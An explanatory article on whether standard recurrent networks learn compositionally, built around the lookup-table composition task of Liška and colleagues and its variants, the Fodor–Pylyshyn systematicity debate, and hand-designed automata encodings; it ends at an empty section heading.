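# Compositional learning in standard recurrent networks: what lookup-table experiments show

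## Recurrent networks and the question of compositional behaviour

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. Compositional learning means acquiring skills that several problems share and recombining them to solve new problems. People do this all the time in language and arithmetic. Researchers have argued since the late 1980s over whether neural networks do it too, given only ordinary training and no component built for the purpose. For recurrent networks, some of the most direct evidence comes from a small artificial task in which a network memorises arbitrary lookup tables and must then apply them one after another.

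### How a recurrent network works

At each step t the network takes in one item, coded as a vector of numbers x_t, and combines it with its hidden state, the vector of activations left over from the previous step. The result is the new hidden state:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

The function F is the same at every step. In the plainest design, the simple recurrent network, F multiplies each of the two vectors by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds the results together with a constant vector, and squashes every entry into a fixed range. A common form is h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), which keeps the entries between −1 and 1. Order matters because F combines each item with a hidden state that depends on the items before it. "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" therefore generally leave the network in different states, even though they contain the same words. A further layer turns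 the hidden state into a probability for each possible symbol, and the network outputs the most probable one.

A recurrent network stores information in its weights and its hidden state. The weights hold what the network learned in training and stay fixed afterwards, while the hidden state changes with each input item. To apply one memorised function to the result of another, the network must have both functions in its weights and use its hidden state to carry the intermediate result and some record of what remains to be done.

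Simple recurrent networks have trouble keeping information over many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, so a 0 erases an entry and a 1 leaves it unchanged. The forget gate scales the old contents of the cell, the input gate scales the new values added to it, and the output gate scales what passes from the cell to the hidden state. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the cell can hold a value for many steps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does a similar job with two gates and no separate cell. One gate sets how much the old hidden state contributes to a proposed new state, and the other sets how the old and proposed states are mixed.

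These gates provide general-purpose memory and are not specific to composition. The term "standard recurrent network" therefore covers the simple recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, as long as the designer has added no modules or controller for composing functions. According to *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018), the usual approach since the early 1990s has been to add such parts, with separate modules for separate tasks and a controller that selects which module to call. The designer then has to decide in advance what the modules are and how they can combine, although ideally the network would learn much of this itself.

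Researchers often use two connected recurrent networks, called an encoder-decoder or sequence-to-sequence model, to turn one sequence into another. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, give the equations for the version they tested on simple navigation commands. The encoder reads the whole input of T items and ends in the hidden state h_T. The decoder starts from that vector (g_0 = h_T), which is its only information about the input. It then writes the output one symbol at a time, updating its state by the rule g_t = f_D(g_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), where a_{t-1} is the previous output symbol.

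Attention removes that bottleneck. At each output step i, a small scoring function compares the decoder's previous state with every encoder hidden state h_t. A softmax turns the scores into weights α_it, which are positive and sum to 1. The decoder then receives the weighted sum c_i = Σ_t α_it h_t as an extra input. If nearly all the weight falls on one input position, the decoder in effect looks up that position. Training adjusts the scoring function along with the rest of the model, and in the ordinary setup no one specifies which position the decoder should use.

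The network is trained by gradient descent, starting from small random weights. The training program presents an example, compares the network's output with the correct one and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy. To compute the cross-entropy, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave each correct symbol and adds these up over the output. The program then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, sometimes millions.

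The standard way to train a recurrent network is backpropagation through time, which treats the network as a chain of copies, one for each step, all sharing the same weights, and passes the derivative backwards along the chain. Each step back multiplies the derivative by a factor. If that factor is typically 0.5, the derivative that reaches an item ten steps back is about a thousandth of its original size, so that item has hardly any influence on the update. This is the vanishing gradient problem. An LSTM eases it, because a cell whose forget gate is near 1 passes the derivative back almost unchanged.

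The loss depends only on the training examples. Two settings of the weights that give equally good answers on all of those examples therefore get the same loss, even if one composes functions and the other has memorised every answer separately. Liška and colleagues note that nothing in the training in their experiments explicitly rewarded success on new problems.

### Composing and memorising

For Liška and colleagues, a system behaves compositionally if it stores the constituent functions and combines them to solve problems on which it never trained, rather than memorising each problem whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) with the example of learning a language from an enormous phrase book. You could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on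 Granny's mat, because any page can be learned without the rest. Someone who has learned the words and the sentence pattern can form the second sentence without being taught it.

The number of combinations that a learner avoids storing by composing grows quickly with the length of the chain. Eight functions make 64 ordered pairs, if a function may follow itself, and 512 chains of three. A learner that composes needs the eight functions and a way to apply one to the output of another, while a learner that memorises needs a separate entry for every pair and chain and has none for a new combination.

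A perfect score on trained problems therefore doesn't show which kind of learner we have. The test has to use problems left out of training, and what a good score shows depends a good deal on how new those problems are. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revive a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994 for language learning. At the weak end, a system handles new combinations of familiar words, provided that each word appeared in the same grammatical position during training. At the strong end, it handles words in positions they never occupied in training, so two networks that both "generalise to new sentences" can be at opposite ends of the scale.

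Any such score is also limited in what it can establish, because it measures behaviour. Vegner and colleagues warn that a network may pass a test by a shortcut that involves no reusable parts, if the test permits one. A network may also contain well-structured representations and still fail because a later stage doesn't use them. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell these cases apart.

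### The dispute behind the question

The phrase-book comparison comes from an argument about the human mind. In the 1980s many psychologists were taking up connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple connected units instead of rules operating on symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thought and language are systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".

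Systematicity is to be expected on the classical view, in which mental representations have parts arranged in a structure. A mind that has the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase", and has "John", "the girl" and "loves" to put in it, can form all four sentences that the pattern allows. A network does not need such a pattern. It can have a unit for "John loves the girl" and no unit for "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism leaves systematicity unexplained. They anticipated the reply that one can choose to build systematic networks, and answered that a theory of mind must also identify the mechanism that makes minds systematic. They did accept that networks might implement a classical system, as electronic circuits implement a computer program.

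Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that being a network does not guarantee systematic behaviour, not that a network cannot behave systematically. Later writing often blurs this distinction. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate it in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, using a language of only four sentences. A list of the four would produce flawless behaviour, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three.

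Connectionists responded to the 1988 argument by criticising it and by building networks. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, did both. He objected that the argument, taken as written, would rule out even the networks that implement classical systems, which everyone agrees are possible. He traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and that pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence.

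Chalmers's experiment used two networks. One compressed 250 sentences, 125 active ones such as "John loves Michael" and their 125 passives, into vectors of 13 numbers. The other trained on 75 of the pairs to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive, without first extracting the words. It was right on all 50 of the remaining active sentences, and the reverse transformation worked equally well. A network that had stored 75 unrelated associations should have done no better than chance. The result is neat but limited, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences, so only the transformation was new. Chalmers offered it as proof that such a network can exist, not as a model of learning, since people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive.

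Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin had already objected to demonstrations of this kind. They said connectionists had to explain why systematicity is necessary, and a working example shows only that it is possible. Chalmers thought this was the wrong demand, since a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, connectionists needed to identify a property that makes a network compositional and explain how networks develop it given any reasonable starting state and training. He thought they had identified the property but not yet explained how it develops.

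The classical account does not fully explain systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Kenneth Aizawa's point that a system can build complex representations out of meaningful parts and still lack systematic relations between them. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that symbolic rules can allow a name in the first position and forbid it elsewhere. They reply that such rules are more complicated and need a special reason, so a symbolic system is systematic by default. That seems right to me as a claim about simplicity, but it does not guarantee that a symbolic system will be systematic.

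The newest replies come from inspecting and testing trained networks. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported human-like systematicity in a transformer, the attention-based architecture behind today's large language models, after training it on a stream of small artificial languages chosen to practise composition. Goodale and Mascarenhas then gave the same model 100 randomly generated expressions from the test grammar, in which made-up words stand for coloured discs and for operations on them. The model got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none. It also failed to learn a rule that repeats an item once or nine times when its training had covered two to eight repetitions. One would expect gaps like these from the 1988 argument.

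In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report evidence more favourable to the connectionist side, including results from recurrent networks. They trained small networks to manipulate lists, such as by reversing them. They then replaced the vector a network had computed for a list with one from an explicit formula that binds each item to its position. The networks' behaviour stayed largely the same, which suggests that ordinary training had produced something close to symbolic structure without anyone designing it in. However, binding an item to a position is simpler than applying one stored function to the result of another.

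### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once one separates three questions, as Liška and colleagues do in their experiments.

One working network is enough to show that suitable weights exist, however they were found. Neither side of the old dispute doubts that some network can compose functions. It is less obvious that a particular recurrent network of fixed size can, because its hidden state has to hold the pending functions and the intermediate result at once. But if the number of functions and the length of the chain are limited, the hidden state has only a modest amount to store.

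An experimenter can test whether gradient descent finds weights that implement a compositional solution when given help, meaning any information beyond the input and the correct final answer. The experimenter might supply target values for the hidden state, mark the input position that attention should use at each step, or require the network to write out its intermediate results. Success shows that training can find a compositional solution, but the experimenter has provided part of it, and more detailed help leaves less for training to find.

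Testing whether gradient descent reliably finds such weights from examples alone requires many training runs, because the random starting weights and the random order of the examples can lead the same network to different solutions. One success in thousands of runs shows that training can find these weights, but it is little evidence of what a typical run will do. Of the three questions, this one is closest to the account of development that Chalmers found missing. A high success rate would mean that ordinary training tends to produce composition on this task. If the rate were low, recurrent networks would be able to compose but have no strong tendency to do so, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said about networks in general.

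## The lookup-table task and what each test measures

To test composition by itself, an experimenter needs sub-skills that a network can certainly learn and that do not reveal what they produce in combination. Liška and colleagues used memorised lookup tables, and several later groups reused their task but changed the input and the test items. These changes matter because a network can do well on one version for reasons that would not help it on another.

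### Building the task

A lookup table gives each of the eight 3-bit strings, from 000 to 111, a 3-bit output, and no two inputs share an output. There are 8! = 40,320 possible tables. Liška and colleagues drew eight of them at random and named them a to h. Every output is a valid input for every table, so all 64 ordered pairs of tables can be applied in sequence.

In their worked example, table g turns 001 into 110 and table c turns 110 into 111, so applying g and then c to 001 gives 110 and then 111. The remaining entries below are arbitrary and only complete the illustration.

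| Input | g | c | g, then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 011 | 101 |
| 001 | 110 | 000 | 111 |
| 010 | 001 | 101 | 000 |
| 011 | 111 | 110 | 100 |
| 100 | 000 | 001 | 011 |
| 101 | 100 | 010 | 001 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 | 110 |
| 111 | 101 | 100 | 010 |

The last column is also a one-to-one table, and it looks as arbitrary as the two that produced it. The order in which the tables are applied also matters. For example, applying c and then g turns 001 into 000 and then 010.

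A table has no rule behind it, so a network can only memorise it. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a survey and test suite for compositional behaviour, calls the lookup-table task a minimal test for that reason. A network that fails at two-step arithmetic may be poor at combining steps or poor at arithmetic. With lookup tables, the experimenter can check that the network has memorised all eight entries of g and all eight of c. If it then fails on g followed by c, the problem is in combining them.

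Using random tables also prevents a shortcut. If the functions were "add one" and "add two", their combination, "add three", would be a simple function that a network might learn directly or already know from another pair. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measured how much such coincidences help. They trained small transformers on chains of six text operations, such as sorting the letters of a string or keeping only its vowels, and tested them on chains left out of training. Different chains often compute the same overall function. Models trained only on final answers scored roughly 80% when every test chain shared its overall function with a training chain, and close to zero when none did. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as unseen only if its overall input-output mapping is new, not just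 its sequence of operation names.

Lookup tables do well by that standard, though not perfectly. Only about one in fifteen random sets of eight tables will have two pairs, out of 64, that define exactly the same mapping. Partial overlap is much more common because there are only eight strings, and any two random tables agree on one of them on average. A network that answers a withheld item by copying from an unrelated task will therefore be right about one time in eight.

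### What the network reads and writes

The network of Liška and colleagues reads one character at a time. An atomic task looks like «NCg:001.» and a composed task like «PCgc:001.». The capital letters mark the type of task, the lower-case letters are the task code, and the full stop tells the network to start answering. For «PCgc:001.» the correct answer is «110111.», which is the result of g, the result of c, and a closing stop. One wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. The code lists the tables in the order they are used, whereas standard mathematical notation puts the last function first.

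In this format the task code comes before the string. The network cannot apply g when it reads the letter g, because the bits have not arrived yet. It has to keep both table names in its hidden state while it reads the three bits, and it can begin the computation only after the last one.

Hupkes, Korrel and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, reversed this order. Their tables are called t1 to t8, and a composed task such as 001 t2 t1 is carried out from left to right. A network can replace 001 with the result of t2 as soon as it reads t2, and replace that with the result of t1 one step later. It then has to remember only the current string, however many tables it has already applied, which matters most for longer chains. Korrel's thesis *From Sequence to Attention* (2018) explains that the format was chosen so that the network can work incrementally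 instead of storing the tables and reversing the order of application.

Hupkes and colleagues also present each 3-bit string as a single symbol, so their network does not have to assemble 001 from three characters or produce its answer bit by bit. This loses little, because the tables are random and the similarity between 001 and 011 does not help predict their outputs. But it removes work unrelated to composition, so scores from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

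Both groups require the intermediate output. Hupkes and colleagues also add a copy of the original string at the start of the output, so with the tables g and c from the example, the input "001 g c" has the answer "001 110 111". Input and output then have the same length, and each output symbol corresponds to one input symbol, which makes it easy to specify the input position an attention mechanism should focus on at each step.

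An intermediate output makes the second step easier because the network receives its own previous output as input. When it has to apply c, it has just produced 110, so the remaining step is close to the atomic task of applying c to 110. Training also gives the network the correct result of the first table for every composed example. Liška and colleagues report that their results were stable when they required only the final answer, so this help does not seem to have been decisive for their network.

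The output format also determines the score expected from random guessing. Hupkes and colleagues put this at 0.2%, or one in 512, because a guesser must get three strings right with eight options for each. A network that copies the input and applies the first table correctly, but guesses the last string, will be right 12.5% of the time, so a score above 0.2% is not evidence of composition.

### What a composer saves

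Eight tables with eight entries each give 64 atomic facts. The 64 pairs of tables, each applied to eight strings, give 512 composed facts. Liška and colleagues withheld two input strings from every pair, or 128 items, and trained the networks on the other 384 together with the atomic tasks.

| | Composer | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| Entries needed for the 448 training items | 64 | 448 |
| Further entries needed for the 128 withheld items | 0 | 128 |

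Training need not produce the solution that stores less, because the loss does not favour it and the network has plenty of room to memorise. The main network of Liška and colleagues has 60 LSTM units, with roughly 19,000 adjustable weights in the recurrent layer alone, which is ample for a list of 448 short facts.

### Guessing by elimination

The answers to the withheld items are partly predictable from the training data. Suppose the experimenter withholds the inputs 001 and 110 from the pair "g, then c". The network sees the other six final answers for that pair in training: 101, 000, 100, 011, 001 and 010. Since combining two one-to-one tables gives another one-to-one table, the two withheld inputs must have the two unused answers, 110 and 111. These six examples don't determine which input gets which answer.

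A learner that worked this out, and knew g from the atomic task, would get the whole answer right half the time without applying c to the result of g. If it also had to guess the intermediate string by elimination, it would be right a quarter of the time. Both rates are above the 12.5% expected from guessing among all eight final strings.

Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, tested whether networks make a similar inference, one that children make when they learn words. A child who is shown a cup and an unfamiliar object and asked for the "dax" tends to pick the unfamiliar object, assuming that the cup already has a name. Gandhi and Lake paired 100 input symbols one to one with 100 output symbols, trained networks on 90 of the pairs, and tested them on the other ten inputs. An ideal learner would put all its probability on the ten unused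 outputs. None of the more than 400 feedforward models did this, and almost all shifted probability towards the familiar outputs as training went on. Recurrent sequence-to-sequence models behaved similarly.

Gandhi and Lake attribute this to the loss. Training pushes the probability of unused outputs towards zero, because any probability they receive is taken from the correct output. The same pressure should exist in the lookup task for a network that treats «gc» as a single name. The answer to «gc» is never 111 in training, so such a network should learn not to answer «gc» with the very strings that elimination would select. The parallel is imperfect, because 111 is a common answer to other tasks and the network is often trained to produce it. *Deep daxes* (2020) also found that mutual exclusivity can arise in neural networks, depending on their learning biases and on how they choose among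 candidate objects. Elimination is therefore unlikely in an ordinary network but not impossible.

As a control, Liška and colleagues trained networks on composed tasks whose codes had no consistent relation to the underlying tables, to measure how much accidental overlaps between tables could raise the score. This control does not rule out elimination, because elimination needs a stable code. Without one, nothing indicates which answers a code has already used up.

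A learner that guesses by elimination in effect tosses one coin for each of the 64 pairs, getting both withheld items right or both wrong. Its expected score is 50%, and the probability that it exceeds 80% is less than one in four million. Elimination therefore cannot account for very high scores, even in a search over tens of thousands of networks. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A network that composed on half the pairs and guessed by elimination on the others would average 75%, which might be mistaken for a nearly complete solution.

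### Four ways to withhold composed tasks

Withholding inputs leaves every pair of tables in the training set, so Hupkes and colleagues added three harder tests that keep whole pairs out of training. Tables t7 and t8 appear in training only as atomic tasks, which excludes the 28 of the 64 pairs that contain either one. Four of those 28 pairs contain only t7 and t8 (t7 t7, t7 t8, t8 t7 and t8 t8). Hupkes and colleagues also removed eight random pairs from the 36 made of t1 to t6, and withheld two input strings for each of the 28 pairs that remained.

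Korrel's thesis spells out the division so that no item falls into two sets:

| Test | Pairs | Items | What the network trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 28 | 56 | the same pair, on six other strings |
| Held-out compositions | 8 | 64 | both tables, in other pairs |
| Held-out tables | 24 | 192 | one table in other pairs, the other only as an atomic task |
| New compositions | 4 | 32 | both tables only as atomic tasks |

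This leaves 168 composed items for training, along with the 64 atomic ones. The network therefore trains on 232 of the 576 items, about 40%, compared with 78% for Liška and colleagues' network. Any lower score on held-out inputs in this version could be partly due to training on a smaller share of the items.

The names vary somewhat between papers. *Transcoding compositionally* (Korrel, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) uses "held-out tables" for all 28 pairs that contain t7 or t8, including the four new compositions. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (Baan, Leible and colleagues, 2019) keeps those four separate and treats them as the hardest case.

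**Held-out inputs.** A high score shows that the network has not stored each answer separately, but it does not show that the network works out the operation from the letters of the task code. The network may have learned from six examples that «gc» as a whole stands for a certain operation, without connecting the letter g to the atomic task g. This is also the only one of the four tests in which elimination can help, because in the others the network has never seen an answer for the pair.

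**Held-out compositions** test the network on codes that were absent from training, such as t1 followed by t2. The network has no stored meaning for the sequence, so it has to treat t1 and t2 as separate symbols with separate effects. Both tables have almost certainly appeared in first and second position in other pairs, so only the combination is new. This puts the test at the weak end of the scale of systematicity that Hadley proposed for language.

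Success on this test does not show where the network learned its tables. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that needs no atomic tasks. In the paper, two pieces of input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the output. In the example tables, "001 g" and "011 c" are equivalent because both lead to 110. Suppose training includes "001 g g" and "011 c g", which both end in 011. A learner can infer that the two beginnings are interchangeable. If it has also seen that "011 c c" ends in 111, it can answer "001 g c" by substitution, even if the pair "g, then c" never appeared in training.

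Because the tables are one-to-one, two different intermediate strings can never give the same result under the same table, so a single shared ending is enough in principle to establish the equivalence. In practice networks need more than one. Chang and colleagues trained transformers on two-step tasks built from random functions, and the models learned to answer items with many shared contexts much sooner than items with few. Their internal activations also grouped together beginnings that led to the same intermediate result. This is arguably more than memorising, since a network that sorts its inputs by intermediate result has in effect computed that result. But it may have learned what the tables do from the composed examples alone, without using the atomic tasks.

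**Held-out tables.** No composed training example contains t7 or t8, so the network cannot solve this test by substitution among composed examples. It learns t7 only from examples where the table is applied by itself to a bare string. A high score shows that the network can use a function learned in isolation as part of a chain, which is what we ordinarily mean by reusing a skill.

A low score is harder to interpret. In an atomic task such as 001 t7, the table name comes straight after the string and ends the input. Of the 24 pairs in this test, 12 have the unfamiliar table first, so its position is familiar but something now follows it. The other 12 have it second, a position it never occupied in training, which puts them at the strong end of Hadley's scale. Pruthi and colleagues found that transformers became steadily less accurate as functions appeared at test in positions they had rarely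 or never occupied in training, even when the models wrote out every intermediate result. A network might therefore have a sound general procedure for chaining tables and still fail because it has learned to apply t7 in only one position. Reporting the two halves of the test separately would help to show whether position caused the failure.

**New compositions.** In a composition such as t7 followed by t8, neither table appeared in a chain during training, so the network can only have learned how to chain them from chains of other tables. Among the four tests, success on this one is the best evidence that the network has learned a procedure independent of the particular functions. But the test has only 32 items, drawn from four pairs, so each item is worth about three percentage points. A network that applies t8 incorrectly whenever it comes second gets half the items wrong. A ten-point difference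 between two networks means little unless it recurs over several random sets of tables and several training runs.

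## Teaching a network its internal states directly

Liška and colleagues first asked whether any setting of the weights would make their network compose lookup tables. To find out, they designed a solution on paper and trained the network to carry it out, supplying the correct hidden state at every step.

### An automaton in 29 units

Their design is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol it reads. A fixed number is enough because there are only eight tables, the strings have three bits, and no chain is longer than two tables. The automaton must track the tables it still has to apply, the current table's input string, its position in the output, and the bits it has already written, since those bits become the next table's input.

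For this experiment the LSTM layer has 29 units, divided into five segments:

| Segment | Units | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | the current table, one unit per table |
| B | 8 | the next table, if there is one |
| C | 6 | the three input bits, two units per bit |
| D | 3 | the output bit to write next: first, second or third |
| E | 4 | the bits of the current result already written, two units per bit |

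In each group of units, one unit is near 1 and the rest are near 0, unless the group has nothing to record, in which case all its units are near 0. Segments A and B together form a small stack of pending tables. Segment E has room for only two bits because the network gets the third from its own previous output character, which it receives at every step along with the next input character.

The 29 units store only what the network needs to look something up, while the weights of two later layers hold the tables themselves. The first of these layers has 10 units. It reads segments A, C and D and passes its result to the output layer, which chooses between 0, 1 and the full stop. For example, if A indicates table g, C holds 001 and D indicates the first bit, the right character is 1, because g turns 001 into 110.

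All 29 units start near 0. The rows below show what the segments hold after each character of «PCgc:001.» that changes them, and what the network then writes.

| Character received | A | B | C | D | E | Character written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | g | – | – | – | – | – |
| c | g | c | – | – | – | – |
| 0, 0, 1 | g | c | 001 | – | – | – |
| . | g | c | 001 | first | – | 1 |
| 1 (own output) | g | c | 001 | second | 1 | 1 |
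| 1 (own output) | g | c | 001 | third | 11 | 0 |
| 0 (own output) | c | – | 110 | first | – | 1 |
| 1 (own output) | c | – | 110 | second | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (own output) | c | – | 110 | third | 11 | 1 |

Composition happens in the seventh row. The network has just written the last bit of g's result, so c moves from segment B to segment A. The two bits in E and the 0 just fed back as input form the new string, 110, in segment C, and D returns to the first position. The segments now hold exactly what they would hold at the same point in the atomic task «NCc:110.», so the later layers need only what they use for atomic tasks. After three more bits, no table is left to apply, and the network writes the closing full stop.

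### Two phases of training

In the first phase, Liška and colleagues trained only the LSTM layer. They generated random input and output strings in the correct format, for both atomic and composed tasks, and worked out the 29 values that the code prescribes at each step. The loss was the mean squared difference between these targets and the actual values. They trained for a million episodes and updated the weights after each one. Because the output bits were random, the LSTM could learn when to store, move and discard information without learning any particular table.

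These targets carry far more information than a correct answer. A composed episode of 15 steps has 435 target values, compared with seven output characters in ordinary training. The targets also shorten the path the error travels back, because the network gets an error signal for segment B at the step where it reads c. Once each state is close to its target, the network only has to learn how to get from one state to the next.

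The second phase began with eight new random tables. Liška and colleagues froze the LSTM's weights and trained the later layers for another million episodes, using only atomic tasks and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. They then tested the network on every input to the 8 atomic and 64 composed tasks, and it answered 96% correctly.

That figure covers all 576 items, of which 512 are composed. Even if every error was on a composed item, the composed score would be about 95%. The remaining errors could easily come from imperfect memorising. One wrong entry in one table spoils one atomic item and up to 16 composed ones, since the entry is the first step in eight of them and the second step in another eight. That alone would bring the total down to about 97%. The later layers also have only about 200 weights to store 64 entries.

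### How much the training supplied

In the second phase, each table appeared only as an atomic task, so all 64 pairs formally count as new compositions, the hardest of the four tests. But the 95% score is much weaker evidence than it would normally be on that test, because the first phase had taught the network to chain tables.

The first phase may even have included every composed prompt. With 64 pairs of tables, eight input strings and 64 possible six-bit outputs, there are only 32,768 different composed episodes. If half of the million episodes were composed and the strings were drawn evenly, each one came up about 15 times. Liška and colleagues do not mention withholding any pairs from this phase. So the LSTM had probably practised the exact sequence of states it needed for each test item, and only the particular tables and their compositions were new. Withholding some ordered pairs of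 letters from the first phase would have shown whether the LSTM had learned a rule for handling two table names or had learned each pair separately.

The wiring also helped. The layer that looks up the answer has no connection from segment B, so it cannot respond differently when a second table still has to be applied. If it had such connections, their weights would have stayed near their random starting values during atomic training, because segment B is close to zero throughout and gradient descent hardly changes a weight whose input is near zero. Those weights would then have interfered with the first composed tasks. Leaving the connections out avoids this problem, but it also builds in the assumption that a table works the same way whatever comes after it.

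This solution also depends on the network writing out the intermediate result. The tables are stored outside the LSTM layer, so that layer receives the result of g only after the later layers have written it out.

The length of the chain is also fixed. A and B hold one table each, so the stack has no room for a third table in the chain. Each further step needs another eight units, and a ninth distinct table would need an extra unit in every segment of the stack. Liška and colleagues accept the limit on length, noting that finite-state automata do not support infinite recursion.

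The experiment shows that an LSTM of this size can compose tables, and that gradient descent can find weights that do so when the experimenter specifies the states. This was not guaranteed, since gradient descent might have failed to fit the transitions, or small errors might have built up over 15 steps. But the network did not discover the division into segments, the stack or the moment to switch tables. Liška and colleagues acknowledge that their code need not be a natural solution, and that a network trained only on inputs and outputs might never find one. Their second experiment removes the state targets to test this.

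### Automata built by hand

Earlier results already implied that suitable weights should exist. In the 1940s McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build logic gates from units that output 0 or 1 depending on whether their input exceeds a threshold. A finite automaton can be built from such gates, so a recurrent network of threshold units can simulate any finite automaton. Later work on units with graded outputs found that what a network can compute depends on how precisely a unit can store a number and how many units are available.

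Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, allowed unlimited precision. Their units output 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. The weights and activations are rational numbers with no limit on their digits, so a single unit can store a whole stack of bits as a fraction in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the bit 0, and the digit 3 stands for the bit 1. If q is the current value and b the new bit, putting b on top of the stack gives

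q' = q/4 + b/2 + 1/4

A stack containing only the bit 0 has the value 1/4. Adding a 1 on top gives 1/16 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 13/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2, which is 1.25 here, and the unit cuts this off at 1. To remove the top bit, it computes 4q − 2b − 1 and gets back 1/4. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the possible values, so one fixed linear formula can distinguish a 0 on top from a 1.

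Siegelmann and Sontag used two such stacks to simulate the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. They estimated that 1,058 units are enough for a network that can run any program. Unlike the 29-unit code, this network has no fixed limit on the number of pending tables. But each bit on the stack takes two binary digits, and an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold only 12 bits, enough to name four tables when there are eight to choose from.

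*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds two reservations. The simulation may run for as many steps as it needs, whereas practical networks usually take a number of steps proportional to input length. A slight change in the weights can also ruin such a finely coded stack, so gradient descent seems unlikely to find one. Siegelmann and Sontag built their weights by hand, and their result concerns what a network can represent under generous assumptions.

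*Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) uses smooth sigmoid units, which are closer to those in practical networks. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so each step leaves a small error. Over a long input, these errors might accumulate until the network treats one state as another.

Strong weights can prevent this. Take a unit whose next value depends on its present value x by the rule

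x' = σ(w(x − 1/2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With w = 10, a value that has fallen to 0.80 rises to 0.95 and then to 0.99, where it stays. A value of 0.20 falls towards 0 in the same way. With w = 2, 0.80 drops to 0.65, then to 0.57, and keeps moving towards 1/2, so the stored bit is lost. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) uses the same property, a pair of stable values between 0 and 1, to keep the states of an automaton distinct.

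Omlin and Giles set a small share of the weights by hand in a second-order network, which multiplies activations and inputs rather than only adding them. They proved that the network accepts exactly the same strings as a given automaton if the weights are strong enough for the network's size. In tests on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, the strength needed stayed almost constant, but they also found extreme automata for which it grows with the number of states. Their construction keeps its states stable without unlimited precision. As with Siegelmann and Sontag, though, the designer has to know the automaton in advance.

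### Why 29 units are enough

A network with D units and k bits of precision per unit has at most 2^(kD) states. As *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out, this makes every recurrent network of fixed precision a finite automaton. If each of Liška and colleagues' 29 units counts as one bit, the layer has about 537 million possible states. The lookup task uses only roughly 5,100 of them, based on a count of the valid contents of the five segments.

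Constructions that work for every automaton need many more units. Siegelmann (1996), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata*, proved that a network with 3sm units can simulate any automaton with s states and m input symbols. The units can have almost any activation function that levels off at different values for large positive and large negative inputs. With 5,100 states and an input alphabet of 16 characters, the network would need about 245,000 units. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs, can be smaller. Terzić (2025), in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*, describes one in which a single layer of dimension N can emulate any automaton with N states, which would still mean a dimension of about 5,100.

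The 29-unit code is smaller because it records the parts of a state in separate segments, so each new part only adds to the number of units. If every combination of current table, next table and input string had its own unit, each new part would multiply that number. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, prove a general result of this kind for simple recurrent networks. For the hardest automata, the number of units has to grow with the square root of the number of states. For some automata whose memory is a stack of limited depth, it need only grow with the logarithm of the number of states, because different parts of the hidden state can hold different items on the stack.

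Their result builds on *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), which studied nested brackets of k types up to m levels deep. A finite-precision recurrent network can generate such strings with memory proportional to m log k, and no network can do it with less. Segments A and B store pending tables much as those networks store unclosed brackets.

A solution is not necessarily easy to learn just because a network can represent it compactly. Svete and colleagues suspect that networks favour solutions they can represent simply, but they leave open whether networks can learn them. Liška and colleagues' first experiment answers part of that question for one small automaton by giving every unit a target during training.

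### State targets in later models

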